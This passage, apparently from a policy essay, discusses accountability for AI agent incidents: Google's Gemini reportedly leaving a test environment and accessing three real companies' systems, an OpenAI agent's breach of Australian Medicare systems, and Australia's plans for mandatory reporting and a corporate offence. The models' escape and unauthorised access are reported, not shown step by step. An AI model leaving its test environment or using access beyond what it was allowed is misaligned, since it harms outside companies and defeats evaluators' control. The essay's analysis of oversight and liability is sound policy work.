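Tests of a model's hacking ability add another party, the outside evaluator. In 2026, models from Google and Meta entered other companies' systems during tests that involved Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI security. Few details are public. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short article on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini left its test environment in May and gained access to the systems of three real companies. Of the two models, it covers only Google's, and it doesn't identify who was watching the test, who discovered the access, who answered for it or what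 changed.

Those questions are harder to answer when one company supplies the model and another helps run the test. The developer may expect the testing firm to keep the model inside the test environment, while the testing firm may rely on what the developer told it about the model's abilities. The three companies whose systems Gemini entered had no contract with either that would settle those questions. Before a test starts, the developer and the testing firm should agree in writing who watches it, who can stop it and who must call an outsider whose system the model reaches. Both should probably have that last duty, because a second call does no harm and the outsider would be left exposed if nobody called.

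### Australia's plans for new law

When OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August, it could decide for itself whether to tell the government. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. He promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that could impose significant penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. The recommendation on reporting only asks the government to "consider" making it mandatory with a time limit, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, so outsiders can't check how well the recommendations match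 the findings.

The government has not said how soon companies would have to report. If the limit were 72 hours from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by about 15 August, 26 days before it did. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days when nobody had noticed the breach. A limit that runs from discovery also gives companies a reason not to look hard for breaches. The planned protection from some penalties for companies that report promptly would help a little, and a separate duty to monitor agents would help more.

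The review also recommended considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A company can be guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it shows it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to prove that an executive knew about the bribe. A similar offence would suit AI agents, because a court couldn't easily establish intent when software acted, and the company would have to produce evidence of its controls. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

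An offence like this would punish the company, not the person who decided that nobody needed to watch the agent. To hold that person accountable, Australia would need something closer to its Financial Accountability Regime, which already puts legal duties on named executives at banks, insurers and pension funds.
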